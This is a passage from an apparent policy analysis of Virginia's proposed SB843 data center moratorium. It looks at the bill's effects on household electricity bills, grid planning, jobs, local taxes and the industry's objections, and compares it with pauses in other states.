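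A moratorium could affect PJM's plans before it affected demand. If developers could not get approvals, Dominion would sign fewer construction contracts and should submit lower figures to PJM. PJM plans transmission about five years ahead, so a lower forecast in January 2028 could lead it to drop lines it would otherwise want by about 2033. PJM would drop them only if it believed that the projects were gone or at least delayed. If it expected all of them to return in July 2030, it might leave the lines in the plan.

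Virginia's new energy plan, published around the beginning of October 2026, sets out ways to meet rising demand and make data centers responsible for the grid costs they add, according to Thrasher's *Virginia energy plan targets rising power demand, affordability and data-center costs* (2026). But a state energy plan does not require a county to approve a particular site or Dominion to build a particular line.

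Dominion would have to write the most detailed plan, and the legal deadlines are poorly timed for SB843. Under the Code of Virginia's *Integrated resource plan required* (2026), Dominion must file a full long-range plan by October 15, 2027, and every three years after that, with annual updates in between. It would therefore file three and a half months into the moratorium, after doing most of the work before the moratorium began. Unless the legislature changed the schedule, Dominion's next full plan would be due on October 15, 2030, three and a half months after localities could start approving data centers again. Appalachian Power's first full plan under this schedule is due in 2028.

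## How data centers affect household electricity bills

A new data center raises household bills if it adds more to the cost of the electric system than it pays toward that cost, and lowers them if it pays more than it adds. The outcome depends mostly on how expensive the new power plants and lines are and how regulators divide the cost.

A typical home served by Dominion uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. In July 2025 that cost $149.92, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC)'s *Final Order* (2025) in Dominion's latest rate case. The SCC approved increases of $11.24 a month for 2026 and another $2.36 for 2027, about 70 percent of what Dominion requested. Those figures leave out fuel, which is probably why Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* put the 2026 increase at $16. Many people told the SCC that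 Dominion wanted the money mainly to subsidize data centers. The SCC replied that it tries to charge each group of customers an appropriate share, and that Dominion was also paying more for labor and materials.

### How a utility divides its costs

A power plant or transmission line costs about the same to own whether or not customers use it heavily. Utilities sort their customers into classes, such as homes, small businesses and large industrial users, and the SCC decides how much of these fixed costs each class pays. The simplest rule follows the hour of highest demand, because the utility has to build enough equipment for that hour:

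**Class's share = total cost × (class's demand at the peak ÷ total demand at the peak)**

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and a peak of 10,000 MW. Its one million homes account for 5,000 MW of the peak, so they pay half the cost, or about $42 a month each. If a new data center campus adds 1,000 MW, the peak rises to 11,000 MW and the homes' share of it falls to 45.5 percent.

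| | Total yearly cost | Homes pay | Per home, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | $500 million | $41.67 |
| After, if the utility has spare equipment | $1,000 million | $455 million | $37.88 |
| After, if new equipment costs $100 million a year | $1,100 million | $500 million | $41.67 |
| After, if new equipment costs $200 million a year | $1,200 million | $545 million | $45.45 |

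The old system costs $100,000 a year for each megawatt of peak demand. Adding the data center lowers homes' bills if serving it costs less than that per megawatt, and raises them if it costs more. The SCC could also set aside the formula for the new equipment and charge the data center the full $200 million. If the data center paid that and nothing toward the old system, homes would still pay $500 million.

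According to JLARC, new customers in the past, even large factories, didn't raise other people's costs, because they arrived gradually and the grid had room for them. Data centers are arriving too fast to be added without raising those costs.

Dominion's actual formulas are more complicated. For power plants, it uses a method called average and excess, which divides part of the cost by each class's average use and the rest by how far the class's peak rises above its average. Data centers pay little of the second part because their demand is so steady. In its 2025 order, the SCC told Dominion to start moving away from this method and to present three alternatives at its next rate review, in 2027.

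### Capacity prices

PJM's capacity auction pays power plants to be available in a future year. Dominion pays PJM for the capacity its customers need, then recovers the cost through the base rates that the SCC sets every two years. (Dominion wanted to move this cost to the fuel charge, but the SCC refused. The move would have changed when customers paid, without changing how much.)

The formula above protects homes less here because the auction sets one price for nearly everyone. If a new data center raises the price from $100 to $130 per megawatt per day, the homes in the example pay 30 percent more for the same 5,000 MW, even though their share of the total is smaller.

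State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) gives the main auction price for each year, which runs from June to May:

| Year | Price per MW per day |
|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 |

The last three prices are all at a temporary cap that PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that the auction for 2028–29 had secured capacity worth $16.4 billion but fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement. Only 525 MW came from new plants or upgrades to old ones.

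Data centers account for much of the increase. PJM (2025) raised its peak forecast for the previous auction by about 5,250 MW, nearly 5,100 MW of it for data centers. Joseph Bowring, whose company Monitoring Analytics is PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July 2026 total. He put their share of the last four main auctions at $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion.

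The monitor calculates these figures by comparing actual charges with what customers would have paid if PJM had left data centers out of its forecast. This is sensible for a single auction, but over several years it probably overstates the effect somewhat. With less demand, some owners would have closed old power plants or delayed new ones, so prices would not have stayed as low as the comparison assumes.

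These charges also do not pass straight through to Virginia homes. If a utility bought all its capacity at auction, a home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay less than $3 a month for capacity at a price of $28.92, and about $30 at $325. But Dominion sells the capacity of its own power plants in the auction, so its customers pay only for the shortfall. SCC staff estimates for SB253, a 2026 law on electricity rates, suggest that this net cost is around $5 a month for a typical home. It would grow if demand from Dominion's data center customers kept growing faster than its generating capacity.

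Bowring thinks PJM should make data centers find their own power supply or buy it in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from data center costs. Bowring said they could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules. A separate auction would address the shared price directly, but Virginia has no power to order one.

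PJM planned a special purchase of extra capacity for September 2026. Federal regulators approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it, according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power* (Howland, 2026).

### New power plants

Dominion pays for a new power plant with money from lenders and shareholders. Customers then repay that money over 20 to 40 years, along with a profit. The SCC currently allows Dominion a 9.8 percent return on the shareholders' portion of the money. JLARC found that Dominion assigned 41 percent of its generation costs to homes and 26 percent to the customer class that contained most data centers.

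Households could therefore pay part of the cost of a gas plant that Dominion would not have built without data centers. They would pay more if the data centers never came, or closed after ten years, because the remaining customers would cover the debt. JLARC considered this a real risk because a few technology companies account for so much of the demand that a bad year for one company's AI business could change the forecast.

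The SCC has limited how much households pay in advance for data centers that may never be built. Dominion wanted to base its 2026 and 2027 rates on all its forecast spending on data center connections. The SCC counted only spending on projects with a signed electric service agreement or a signed or pending construction letter. Dominion can ask for the rest later if more data centers arrive than the SCC expected.

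A power shortage can also raise bills, even if no one builds a new power plant. If data centers use up the cheapest electricity on the wholesale market, utilities have to buy from more expensive plants, and every customer pays more for energy.

Customers of the electric cooperatives face a different risk, that of having to cover a data center's unpaid bill. The cooperatives mostly buy power for data centers separately, so their other members don't normally share the cost. But JLARC projected that by 2030 data centers could account for at least 80 percent of the electricity sold by three of Virginia's cooperatives. If one of those data centers failed to pay a very large bill, the cooperative could go bankrupt.

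### Transmission lines and substations

Dominion also pays for transmission up front, then recovers the money through a separate charge that the SCC reviews every year. In JLARC's study, households paid 55 percent of transmission costs, a larger share than they paid of generation costs.

The SCC changed how costs are divided among customers in an order of July 31, 2026. Dominion wanted to collect about $1.5 billion, which would have added $2.90 a month to a typical home's bill. The SCC cut that increase to $0.94, according to Utility Dive. Dorsey's *August 2026 Energy Law Month in Review* (2026) explains that it did so partly by treating large customers as if they used at least 85 percent of the power in their contracts. Data centers in Virginia have been drawing less than half of the power they reserved. The formula now counts a data center that reserves 100 MW and draws 40 MW as using 85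 MW.

The same order required Dominion to write a policy under which data centers pay up front for "direct connect" equipment, the substations and lines that link them to the main transmission grid. TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links* reports that the policy will cover only new or expanding customers, and only equipment that the utility would not have needed without them. Google and Amazon had asked for the payments to be voluntary, but the SCC made them mandatory.

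Aton (2026), in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*, reported that the decision should move hundreds of millions of dollars off the public's bills. Governor Spanberger's administration had asked the State Corporation Commission (SCC) for a change like this, which was an unusual step.

The order postponed a decision on larger lines. A short line to one campus can be charged to that customer, but a 500-kilovolt line such as Golden–Mars serves a whole region, so it is much harder to show how much of it each data center caused. The SCC acknowledged that its policy might miss some upgrades that large customers appear to cause directly, according to News From The States. It said it could consider charging the largest customers as a group for those upgrades. Until it does, households will keep paying part of the cost. Chris Miller of the Piedmont Environmental Council says the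 projects still in question would cost billions of dollars.

**Local distribution equipment** costs households the least, because the minimum payments in Dominion's contracts cover a data center's substation. The cooperatives make data centers pay as construction proceeds. JLARC found that households can bear an indirect cost when Dominion raises the voltage of a line to serve data centers, because it may have to upgrade every substation on that line, including those that serve homes. Households also help pay Dominion's financing costs while a data center's substation is under construction, which probably adds less than a dollar a month to a household's bill.

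### What JLARC and the Berkeley Lab study found

JLARC's 2024 report found that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them, but that their growth would probably raise everyone else's bills. People on opposite sides of the debate quote these two findings. They are compatible because the first concerns the existing grid and the second concerns what utilities would have to add.

For the first finding, the consulting firm E3 independently calculated how Dominion should divide its costs among customer classes, and the result was close to Dominion's rates. The largest differences were in transmission, where E3 would have charged homes 53 percent of the costs instead of 55, and the large-customer class 18 percent instead of 16. JLARC treated these differences as minor, but two percentage points of the $1.5 billion that Dominion sought in 2026 would be $30 million a year.

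JLARC's finding also applied to a class that combined data centers with factories and other large customers. In the 2025 rate case, Dominion separated out the largest, steadiest users, which are mostly data centers. A low rate of return means that customers pay little relative to the cost of serving them. The Virginia State Corporation Commission found that this group provided a 6.28 percent return in 2024, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting, while the other large customers provided 20.75 percent. The gap was wider for transmission alone, at 3.01 percent versus 22.41 percent. JLARC's average was probably accurate, but it seems to have masked underpayment by data centers because factories in the same class overpaid.

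For the second finding, E3 modeled the grid under two levels of demand growth, with and without Virginia's clean energy law. JLARC used the results to estimate how much data centers would add to a typical Dominion household's monthly bill, in 2024 dollars. In 2023, that household paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission.

| Growth in demand | Added by 2030 | Added by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
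| Unconstrained, meeting the clean energy law | $23 | $37 |
| Unconstrained, without the law | $22 | $33 |
| Half of unconstrained, meeting the law | $7 | $14 |
| Half of unconstrained, without the law | $6 | $14 |

JLARC thought utilities would find it very difficult to build enough infrastructure for the $37 case, the figure that gets the most attention. The $14 case is more plausible but would still be difficult. Both figures could be too low because they leave out distribution and some transmission costs. They could also be too high, because JLARC assumed that regulators would keep dividing costs as they did in 2024, and the SCC has since changed several of its rules.

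By contrast, a 2025 study by the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared electricity prices across states and found that growth in demand can lower average rates. This is consistent with the formula when a utility has spare equipment, because more customers then share the same fixed costs.

The result is evidence against the claim that new demand always raises bills, but it doesn't establish whether data centers raise household bills in Virginia. The study measured the average rate across all customers. If homes pay 15 cents per kWh and data centers pay 8, each new data center lowers that average even if no home's rate changes. The study also used prices from before capacity costs jumped in June 2025. Virginia is now short of both power lines and power plants, so meeting the next few gigawatts of demand will probably cost more than before.

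### The new rate class

From January 1, 2027, Dominion's largest customers will have their own rate class, called GS-5. It covers sites with a demand of at least 25 MW and a load factor of at least 75 percent, meaning that their average use is at least three-quarters of their peak. The SCC set these terms:

- **Contract:** 14 years, which can include up to four years of building up to full use. A customer that leaves early must pay the minimum charges for the remaining years, unless another customer takes over the capacity.
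- **Minimum charges:** The customer pays for at least 85 percent of its contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and at least 60 percent for generation, whether or not it uses the power.
- **Collateral:** $1.5 million per megawatt, less up to 70 percent for customers with good credit.

A 100 MW data center that used only 40 MW would therefore pay for 85 MW of transmission and 60 MW of generation. It would have to put up between $45 million and $150 million before it started. A developer who hopes to sell a site at a profit may not have that much money, so the class could also remove some speculative projects from Dominion's queue.

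The minimum charges don't apply to customers that Dominion served before 2016, and the contract and collateral rules cover only agreements that new customers sign from 2027 on. New data centers that buy power from another supplier still pay the generation minimum, because otherwise a company could let Dominion build a plant for it and then leave. There are a few exceptions for customers who had chosen another supplier earlier.

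GS-5 mainly protects households from paying for equipment that nobody uses. It protects them less if data centers come as planned but the new equipment is expensive. A separate rate class makes it easier to assign those costs to data centers, but the SCC still has to decide to do so. The minimum generation charge also excludes PJM capacity, the cost that has risen most.

### What SB253 changed

An early version of SB253 would have gone further by directing Dominion to propose charging GS-5 customers for all of the utility's net purchases of PJM capacity, plus the cost of financing those customers' substations until the power came on. Perry's SB339 dealt only with transmission, so the two bills would have covered different costs.

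In a February 5 letter, the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2026) estimated that this version would save a typical home $5.52 a month in 2027 and raise GS-5 customers' bills by 15.8 percent. Royal Examiner reported the household saving as 3.4 percent, which is about right for a monthly bill of $163.52 (the July 2025 bill plus the two approved increases). In the letter itself, the household saving appears only in dollars, and 3.4 percent is the figure for small businesses.

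That proposal would have charged data centers for more capacity than they needed themselves, because GS-5 customers would also have paid for purchases Dominion makes to serve homes and offices. Dominion supported the proposal, perhaps because it would recover the same amount of money regardless of which customers paid.

The final law contains no such transfer. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 56-585.1:2* (2026) requires the SCC to "take all measures to reasonably ensure" that other customers don't subsidize these large users. This requirement applies when the SCC sets generation and distribution rates, so it will first take effect in the 2027 review. The SCC could then adopt something like the original proposal, adopt a milder version, or decide that its existing rules are enough. The $5.52 is therefore an estimate for a rule that Virginia considered but did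 not enact, and there is no reason to expect it on bills in January 2027.

SB253, which became law on May 14, 2026, according to BillTrack50, also lets Dominion continue a program of burying local power lines until 2033. In a second letter, dated February 24, the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2026) estimated that this could cost households up to $2.7 billion over several decades, including financing. The capacity proposal would have saved them about $1.3 billion by 2033. Even with that saving, a typical home would have paid more from 2034, with the extra cost reaching $6.69 a month in 2039. The final law kept the program and let the commission decide whether households would get the saving.

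### Would a pause lower bills?

SB843 would almost certainly not lower household bills while it was in force. Dominion's current base rates run until the end of 2027 and already account for the data centers with signed contracts, most of which the bill would not affect. Households would also keep paying for the power plants and lines that Dominion has already built.

Capacity prices would be even slower to respond. PJM has set them through May 2029 and plans to hold the auction for the following year in December 2026, before Virginia's legislative session begins. If PJM keeps to that schedule, it will have set prices for 35 of the moratorium's 36 months before the ban takes effect.

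After that, a pause could help even before it reduced actual electricity use, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Forecasts can also fall quickly. PJM's special purchase of capacity may shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities lowered their estimates for large customers, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If a moratorium led Dominion to lower its forecast, all of PJM's customers could pay less.

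The benefit would be larger if PJM's price cap ends as planned after the next auction. While a shortage holds the price at the cap, a small drop in demand doesn't lower it. Without a cap, the price could go well above $325, and each gigawatt of demand that Virginia avoided would save customers more.

JLARC warned in 2024 that slowing data center growth in Virginia might not protect Virginians from higher energy prices, because data centers that moved to another PJM state would still raise the capacity price that Virginia shares with that state. A moratorium would more reliably save money on substations and transmission lines in Virginia, though the SCC's new policy will already charge data centers for some of that equipment.

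In JLARC's estimates, halving the growth in demand reduces the added cost in 2040 from $33 a month to $14. If SB843 delayed all new demand from large customers by three years, demand in 2040 would be about 5 GW lower than PJM forecasts, which would remove roughly a fifth of the growth from 2026. As a rough estimate, assuming savings are proportional to the reduction in growth, a typical home would save about $8 a month in 2040, and probably less, since the bill would not delay every project.

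A pause could also cost households a little. Where Dominion has spare equipment, a new data center would help pay for it, and without one, other customers would pay slightly more. The same would happen if Dominion had already started building a power plant for customers who then went to another state. GS-5's exit fees would cover part of that loss, but only for customers who had signed contracts.

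SB843 would therefore probably slow the rise in bills during the 2030s, by a few dollars a month at best. The SCC could save households about as much, and years earlier, by using its 2027 review to charge data centers for more of Dominion's capacity purchases. That would change who pays for capacity in Virginia, but the price would still depend on how many data centers companies build across all 13 states.

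## What a three-year pause would cost, and the industry's objections

Under SB843, Virginia would mainly lose construction work, and most of the loss would come after the first year of the moratorium. Data centers already running would keep their staff and continue paying local taxes. How much of the lost work came back after July 2030 would depend on how many companies waited to build in Virginia instead of building elsewhere.

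### Jobs and construction

In 2024 JLARC estimated that data centers support 74,000 jobs in Virginia and add $5.5 billion a year to workers' incomes and $9.1 billion to the state's GDP. The GDP figure is a little over 1 percent of the state's economy.

Relatively few of those 74,000 people work in a data center. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. If all 340 buildings JLARC counted had that many, they would employ 17,000 people, less than a quarter of the total. JLARC found that most of the benefit comes from construction, and that much of the construction money goes to Virginia businesses that supply materials and services. Some are in parts of the state with no data centers.

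About 1,500 people work on a data center site at the height of construction. If the average over a 15-month project is half that, construction takes roughly 940 worker-years. The building's permanent staff would need almost 19 years to do as much work. The industry therefore has to keep building to support 74,000 jobs, and a ban on approvals would eventually leave it with little to build.

Companies with all their permits could probably keep building after July 1, 2027, so many crews would have work until late 2028, and some on large campuses could have work for longer. Developers would also hurry to get approvals before the deadline, which would bring some construction forward. The worst years for crews would probably be 2029 and 2030, and 2031 might not be much better because localities would have a backlog of applications.

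Suppose construction accounts for three-quarters of the $9.1 billion and continues at full speed in the first year of the moratorium, half speed in the second and quarter speed in the third. By this rough calculation, Virginia would lose about $8.5 billion of output over the three years. If the whole industry closed, it would lose about $27 billion.

The speeds are guesses, and the real loss could be larger because the industry has grown since JLARC did its research. It could also be smaller, because an electrician who isn't wiring a data center can often find work on a hospital or a power plant. JLARC's figure of 74,000 is an estimate of the jobs the industry supports, not of the number of people who would be unemployed without it.

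### What localities would lose

The two main taxes data centers pay localities are the real estate tax on land and buildings and the tax on business personal property, which includes the computers. The second can raise a lot of money because a data center holds so much expensive equipment.

Computers lose value quickly, so the second tax depends on how often companies replace them. Suppose a county charges $4 per $100 of value, and values servers at 50% of their purchase price in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on down to 10% in the fifth. A company that installs $100 million of servers would pay $2 million in the first year and $400,000 in the fifth. If it then replaced them all at the same price, its tax would go back up to $2 million.

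SB843 would not stop companies from replacing servers if the work needed no new permit, or from filling empty rooms in existing data centers. Dominion's data center customers draw less than half of the power in their contracts. A county with many half-full data centers could therefore collect more tax from them during the moratorium without approving new ones.

JLARC found that data centers provided between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue in five localities with relatively mature markets. The 31 percent is almost certainly Loudoun, which has about half of Virginia's data centers. The moratorium would leave that revenue in place, but a county that has paid for schools and roads out of fast-growing data center revenue would have to plan for slower growth and either raise other taxes or spend less than it expected.

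Counties that have few data centers and want more would lose a larger share of what they hoped for. In January 2024, Louisa, Henrico and Frederick counties were lowering taxes or creating zoning classifications to attract the industry, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Industry Sees Increased State-Level Legislative Efforts in Virginia* (2024). Frederick has since moved toward stricter rules. A county with a low tax rate also gets less tax revenue from each data center it attracts.

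JLARC thought that economically distressed localities could benefit from the tax revenue but would have trouble attracting the industry. Many are far from customers, and some, particularly in Southwest Virginia, lack the power supply or the large, flat sites that data centers need. Their best chance is data centers for AI training, which companies can do far from their users. That also makes these projects the easiest to move to another state, so a statewide ban could deprive poor counties of projects that would not have gone to Loudoun.

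### The sales tax exemption

The sales tax exemption Virginia uses to attract data centers saved the industry $928 million in fiscal year 2023. MultiState later put the figure at $1.6 billion a year.

SB843 would reduce the reported cost of the sales tax exemption without bringing the state much money. If a company buys $500 million of servers for a building in Northern Virginia, where the sales tax is 6 percent, the exemption saves it $30 million. If SB843 stops the company from building, the exemption's reported cost falls by $30 million, but the state collects no additional tax because there is no purchase to tax.

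JLARC had suggested a different way to slow the industry. If legislators decided that the energy costs outweighed the economic benefits, they could let the sales tax exemption expire in 2035, as current law provides, end it sooner, or replace it with a partial exemption until 2050. The state would collect tax on whatever equipment companies still bought, an advantage over a moratorium for legislators who want both slower growth and more revenue. But this approach would be harder on existing data centers than a moratorium, because they would pay tax whenever they replaced servers. Company representatives all told JLARC that losing the exemption would hurt Virginia's ability to attract new data centers and keep the ones it has.

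During the 2026 budget dispute over ending the exemption early, House negotiators dropped enforceable environmental standards and proposed a commission to study the industry, according to CCAN Action Fund's *Too Fast and Furious*, a press release from environmental groups. The groups rejected the commission and called for an immediate halt to approvals. The exemption seems to have survived, and the legislature instead approved a new tax on the industry's electricity.

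### The electricity consumption tax

Data center operators now pay the state 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use. This tax, set out in the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), applies from July 1, 2026, through June 30, 2028. McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation*, a paper for the law firm's clients, calls it the first of its kind.

If several companies share a building, whoever is responsible for the electricity account owes the tax. Utilities list it as a separate line on the bill. Operators that generate their own power also pay it, so Vantage gets no tax advantage from running its Sterling data center on gas turbines. The SCC collects the tax monthly. The first collection, in September 2026, covered the period since July 1.

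A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and owes about $9.6 million. The first payment would have been about $1.6 million.

The state can keep no more than $600 million a year from the tax. Anything above that, after the SCC's administrative costs, goes back to the operators in proportion to what they paid. The industry would reach the cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average draw of 6.2 GW. PJM forecast that large customers in the Dominion zone, nearly all of them data centers, would draw about 7.1 GW at the summer peak in 2026. If they average 90 percent of that over the year, the tax would raise a little over $610 million.

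Virginia should therefore collect close to the maximum from its existing data centers, and SB843 would hardly affect the total. The tax also ends only a year after the moratorium would begin. Even if legislators renewed the tax with the same cap, new data centers would add almost nothing to the state budget through it, because the state would have to refund the extra money. They would lower the net cost for existing operators by spreading the $600 million across more companies.

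The new tax recovers less than two-fifths of what MultiState estimates the exemption costs. Pause to Protect Virginia, a campaign for a moratorium, still argues that data centers should get no "lucrative tax breaks" without major reforms and should pay all the costs of their energy demand.

### Who opposes the pause

On November 11, 2026, more than a dozen environmental groups gathered near a hyperscale data center under construction in Hanover County, north of Richmond, to ask for a statewide pause. The county had allowed the project by right. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition responded that a "top-down, statewide moratorium is the wrong approach" (Heckt 2026, *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium*). She said states that signal they are "closed for business and investment" risk losing investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue to neighboring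 states.

Riley also said that many local governments, economic developers, business leaders and labor unions agreed with her. She didn't name any in the statement, but construction unions have a clear reason to agree, because their members do the work that SB843 would stop first. A project that starts in 2032 does little for an ironworker who loses a job in 2029 and may have left Virginia by then.

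Local governments are more divided than Riley's statement suggests. In August, Spotsylvania's supervisors had asked for a statewide moratorium, and Loudoun's supervisors adopted their own pause six days after the rally. But a county that wants control over its own approvals could still object to the state making the decision, and Riley appeals to that concern with the word "top-down."

Dominion earns a return for shareholders on the plants and lines it builds, so it could lose future profits if a moratorium reduced the need for new ones in the 2030s. It would probably still have plenty of work during the moratorium, because customers with signed contracts would be waiting for power. When Dominion opposed HB155 in 2026, it argued that the bill put the SCC into local siting decisions. That argument would apply more strongly to SB843, which would take the decision away from localities altogether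 for three years.

### Would companies build in other states?

Riley's warning about neighbors is the industry's best argument. If a company moved its project from Loudoun to Ohio, Virginia would lose the construction work and the taxes, and its residents would save little on their electricity bills because they would still share a power market with the new data center.

Some companies could not move easily. A business that chose Ashburn because its customers and their networks are there would get a worse site in Ohio. Moving would save others less time than they hoped, because they would have to buy land, win local approval and join another utility's queue.

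Dominion's queue also weakens the threat. A company that asked for power in late 2026 would probably have to wait until after 2031 anyway. If it could keep its place in the queue during the moratorium, SB843 might delay its opening only slightly. A company that can't wait until 2031 already has a reason to leave Virginia. This argument holds only if SB843 would let Dominion keep studying and preparing connections during the moratorium.

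Other states are becoming less generous as well. In May 2026, 28 of the 38 states with tax incentives for data centers were considering whether to end or reduce them, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). McGuireWoods reports that Ohio's governor has suspended new requests for tax exemptions and that Illinois has paused new incentive agreements. Both states are in PJM's territory.

Even if most of the country opposes data centers, a company needs only one good site. West Virginia is also part of PJM, and at least one firm is already marketing a data center site there. AI training campuses are the most likely to move because they don't need to be near Ashburn, and they are often among the largest projects.

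### Would existing data centers become more valuable?

A ban on new competitors usually helps existing businesses. If companies still wanted space in Northern Virginia and nobody could approve more, landlords could raise the rent. Land with an approved site plan would become scarce and expensive, while owners of neighboring farmland would lose whatever a developer might have paid for it. Smaller technology companies and online retailers would pay more because they rent space in other people's data centers, while Amazon and Google could wait out the moratorium in buildings they own.

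This objection is awkward for the industry to make, because many of the companies that would gain are in the industry. It is still a fair criticism of a bill whose sponsor complains about a "billion-dollar industry."

The effect would be limited because many tenants could rent in another state, and projects with approvals would keep adding space for a year or more. Localities would recover a little of the gain, since higher rents and land prices raise real estate assessments. The legislature could recover more by taxing existing data centers more heavily during the moratorium, though the $600 million cap on the electricity tax prevents that for now.

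### Do investors need certainty?

Data center companies told JLARC that they compare locations by the cost of owning a site over 15 to 20 years. Over that period, a three-year delay may matter less than the risk that the state will ban approvals again, perhaps when a company has built two of five planned buildings. Investors would want a higher return to cover that risk, or would choose a state where they thought it was smaller.

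Virginia has already given them reasons to worry. In 2026 alone, the Senate tried to end a tax exemption eight years early, and the legislature created a new tax and tightened the rules on generators. McGuireWoods warns its clients that projects in progress "cannot rely on prior assurances or expectations," citing changes in Pennsylvania that affected applications already under way. The firm's examples are real, though it has a reason to stress this kind of risk because it sells advice on it.

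Perry's bill would end the pause on July 1, 2030, a date companies can plan construction around. They couldn't do that with the pause sought by the groups in Hanover County, which would last until Virginia adopts stricter rules on water, siting and energy infrastructure.

Developers can't plan for the rules that would apply when the moratorium ends, because SB843 reportedly doesn't require anyone to write them. The legislature could answer much of the industry's objection by setting a deadline for new rules, say in 2029, well before the moratorium ends. Developers could then use the final year to design projects that comply.

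Supporters of a pause would also say that the present arrangement is uncertain for everyone else, including homeowners near proposed power lines, who can't plan 15 years ahead either. Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center told the Hanover rally that utility rules were changing but that the process was "slow" and "incomplete."

### Delay compared with permanent loss

Virginia has more than 400 operating data centers and about 280 planned or proposed, according to figures Heckt cites. Some of the 280 would already have approval by July 2027, and others would never have gone ahead. The cost of SB843 depends on what happens to the rest.

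If a company waits and builds the same data center three years later, the state gets the same jobs and taxes, only later. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a dollar that arrives three years late is worth about 86 cents today, so the delay costs Virginia 14 percent of the project's value to the state. If the company leaves for good, Virginia loses all of it. For a group of similar projects, where *L* is the share that leaves:

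**Share of value lost = L + (1 − L) × 0.14**

| Blocked projects that leave for good | Value that Virginia loses |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| One in ten | 22% |
| One in four | 35% |
| Half | 57% |

The loss rises quickly, so a legislator who is unsure about SB843 should care more about how many companies would leave than about whether the moratorium lasts two years or three. A longer wait would presumably also drive more of them away. The table leaves out costs to particular people, such as construction workers who lose three years of wages or a developer who can't repay a loan.

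A pause can drive a project away permanently, as happened in Oldham County, Kentucky. The county adopted an indefinite moratorium on data center applications. An earlier draft would have exempted applications already submitted, but the final version did not. A developer that had applied to build a 100 MW data center then gave up the project in that county, according to Troutman. Developers could wait out SB843 more easily because it has an end date, but press accounts mention no exemption for pending applications, and the developers who filed them have already spent money on their sites. Such an exemption would probably keep some projects in Virginia that would otherwise leave, but it would also weaken the moratorium.

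The sales tax exemption expires in 2035, which gives companies another reason to leave. A data center that opened in mid-2028 would have about seven years of tax-free purchases, while one approved in July 2030 and opened a year later would have about four. Legislators could extend the exemption to make up for the lost years, but the state would then be giving up tax revenue to compensate companies for a delay it had imposed.

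Keeping those companies would also undo part of what Perry wants. If every project returned in 2030, Virginia would recover most of the jobs and tax revenue but would still have to build most of the power lines later. If many projects left for good, the state would need fewer lines and substations but would lose the jobs and tax revenue from those projects.

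## Data center pauses elsewhere in the United States

A company that left Virginia to avoid SB843 could face a pause elsewhere. New York, Texas and several Maryland counties stopped some data center approvals in the summer of 2026. Governors and county governments imposed these pauses, while state legislatures have had less success. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills. By mid-July, only Maine's and New York's had reached a governor, and neither governor had signed.

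| Pause | Who acted, and how | Minimum size | Main exemptions | Length | Work to do during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, SB843 | Proposed state law | None reported | None reported | 3 years | None reported |
| New York bill | Legislature passed it; unsigned in early September 2026 | 20 MW | Projects under construction; changes to existing permits; public research | 1 year | Environmental impact report |
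| New York order | Governor, by executive order | 50 MW | Complete applications; manufacturing, medical care, education, research | About 1 year | Environmental impact statement |
| Texas, grid connections | Governor, by letter to regulators | None stated | Operating data centers | From August 3, 2026, until an audit is done | Audit of proposed projects |
| Texas, environmental permits | Governor, by letter to the state agency | Not reported | Not reported | September 21 to mid-November 2026 | Same audit, plus one on water |
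| Montgomery County, Maryland | County, by executive order | Not reported | Not reported | 6 months | Council bill on a longer pause and a size cap |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | County moratorium | Not reported | Not reported | 2 years | Not reported |
| Maine | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it | "Large-scale" projects | Not reported | 18 months | Not reported |

### New York's bill and the governor's order

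New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, by votes of 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Under the act, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation could not issue any approval for one year to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more.

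The ban in the New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) covers any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval." The press quotes SB843's ban on state approvals in almost the same words, so Perry may have borrowed from New York. The New York text would also let the department modify or renew existing permits, and it would exempt companies that started construction before the ban took effect. Coverage of SB843 leaves both points open.

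During the freeze, the department would prepare a report on the industry's use of electricity, water and farmland, its pollution and noise, and the public money it receives. The report would have to recommend new laws and rules where they were needed. The department would take public comments on a draft for at least 120 days and hold hearings in at least five regions. The final report would be due 18 months after the bill became law. If the ban took effect on signing, New York could start approving data centers again six months before that deadline.

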